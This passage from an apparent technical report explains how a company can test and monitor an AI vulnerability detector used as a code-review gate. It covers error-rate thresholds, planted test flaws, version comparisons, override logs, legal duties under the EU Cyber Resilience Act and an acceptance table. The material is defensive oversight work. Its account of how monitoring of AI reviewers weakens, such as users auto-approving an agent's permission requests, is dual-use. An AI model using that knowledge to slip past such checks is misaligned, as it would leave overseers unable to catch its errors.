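For this company, Amazon's limit allows about a hundred times as many false alarms as Google's. Precision of 50% is a sensible minimum for a gate, given Axelsson's evidence that operators stop trusting alarms that are wrong half the time. At that precision, and at 20 minutes per finding, the company would spend 60 hours a year checking findings. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.9%, the company can run the detector on 2,000 consecutive changes and pass it only if it raises no more than 10 false alarms.

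The number of vulnerable changes, 100, is the least certain input because the company knows only about the flaws that somebody has found. If there were 200, a sole reviewer with a 10% miss rate would let 20 through, and the company would need a 5% miss rate to let only 10 through. It should repeat the calculation with a pessimistic estimate of vulnerable changes before choosing a threshold.

### Checks after the detector goes into use

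A detector that passes its acceptance test can get worse later, so the company should keep measuring it. One way is to plant 20 flaws a month in test changes that look like ordinary ones but can't be merged, and suspend the gate if the detector misses six or more. With a miss rate of 10%, this rule would cause a needless suspension about once every seven years. If the miss rate rose to 30%, the rule would suspend the gate in 58% of months, so it would probably catch the decline within two months. It wouldn't reliably catch a smaller decline, such as from 10% to 15%.

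The company should also repeat the acceptance test whenever the model, prompt or harness changes. It helps to run the old and new versions on the same flaws and count those that only one of them finds. Suppose, out of 100 flaws, the old version finds 14 that the new one misses, and the new one finds 6 that the old one misses. The new version looks worse, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The company should therefore test more flaws before deciding, and keep the old version running until then. If the provider replaces models without notice, the company can't keep the old version running, and the detector shouldn't be a gate.

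Developers will overrule some findings, and the company should log who did so and why. A second person can check a random sample of these decisions each month. When someone later discovers a vulnerability, the log also shows whether the detector had caught it. A high rate of overruled findings doesn't prove that the detector is wrong. Google had a check for calls with too many arguments, and about once a week a developer reported it as mistaken. The check was right every time, and the reports stopped after Google rewrote the message to explain the problem more clearly.

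The rule for switching the gate off should be written in advance and should name the person who decides. When the gate is off, or a scan fails to finish, changes should wait for a human reviewer. For the company in the example, that means reviewing about 40 changes per working day, which takes about 13 hours at 20 minutes each. If the company has nobody to do that work, it will be under pressure to let changes through unreviewed.

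A detector can also abstain, referring a change to a person when it is unsure. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that does this for a coding agent's actions. It approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks the user about the rest. In a week of sessions that Kiro's developers analysed, users had approved 97.1% of the agent's requests for permission, and 13.4% of sessions started with the requests switched off. These were requests to run tools, not to review code, but code reviewers who receive too many pointless referrals may well start approving them automatically too.

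Abstention helps only if the referred changes contain more than their share of the flaws. Suppose the detector would otherwise pass 10 flaws a year, and it refers 500 of the changes it would have passed. If it chose them at random, they would contain about half a flaw on average. If they instead contain 6 of the 10 flaws, reviewers who catch 80% of those would cut the number reaching users from 10 to about 5, with 167 hours of review. The company can measure how well the detector selects changes for review by counting how many planted flaws it refers.

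OpenSSF recommends turning each fixed vulnerability into a regression test, a static analysis rule or a fuzzing setup. Unlike the detector, a regression test gives the same protection after the detector's model changes, but only against flaws that somebody has already found.

### What law and official guidance require

The main new law on this subject is the European Union's (2024) Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, including most software sold in the EU. From December 11, 2027, manufacturers must "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act's essential requirements don't set a maximum miss rate or specify whether a person or an AI does the reviewing, but technical standards under the Act could add such details.

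The duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities has applied since September 11, 2026. According to TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), it also covers organisations that support open source projects, though they are exempt from penalties.

Because the Act bans known vulnerabilities, a manufacturer that runs a detector and leaves thousands of findings unread may struggle to argue that it didn't know about a flaw described in one of them. The Act's list of essential requirements doesn't settle whether an unread finding counts as knowledge, but the risk is another reason not to generate more findings than people can check.

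In its Secure Software Development Framework (2022), the US agency NIST asks developers to decide whether people, tools or both should examine their code, and then to carry out that examination. The framework doesn't set an acceptable error rate. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's contractual standard, requires a review of custom software before release. Anyone who does that review by hand can't be the code's author, but the standard has no equivalent rule for a model that reviews its own code.

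OpenSSF's voluntary guide from October 2026 advises developers to evaluate every proposed change and to require automated tests and human peer review before merging an AI-written patch. It also recommends having a way to shut the AI down and repeating searches with several approaches until they stop finding anything useful. OpenSSF presents these as general principles, and its summary of the guide gives no error rate that a detector must meet.

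None of these documents sets a numerical bar for AI reviewers, so an organisation can comply with them and still use a detector that misses most flaws. Some vendors have more specific rules. GitHub doesn't let its AI findings block a merge, and Anthropic requires a person to approve every patch that its Mythos 5 scans suggest, according to TNW.

### An acceptance table

The thresholds below are for the company with 10,000 changes a year. Another organisation should recalculate them from its own tolerance for harm. The test flaws should be private or newer than the model's training data, and should resemble those in the code the detector will check.

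| Use | Evidence | Threshold | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 100 random findings from those that people will read, judged by the code's maintainers | At least 60 worth fixing, which puts precision above half; no more findings a week than people can check | Existing reviews and tests continue in full |
| Filter | Warnings about at least 29 real flaws of each type | None of the 29 discarded, which shows that it keeps over 90% of that type | Rejected warnings stay on a searchable list; people review any type that falls short |
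| Gate, with human review | 30 flaws and 2,000 consecutive changes; a test of how many flaws people catch after the detector passes them | At most 2 flaws missed and 10 false alarms; people catch at least half of what the detector passes | People review every change; a change waits if its scan doesn't finish |
| Sole reviewer | 49 flaws and 2,000 consecutive changes; a trial in observe-only mode | No flaws missed and at most 10 false alarms; only code where a flaw would do little or reversible harm | Monitoring and quick withdrawal after release; people take over if a monthly check fails |
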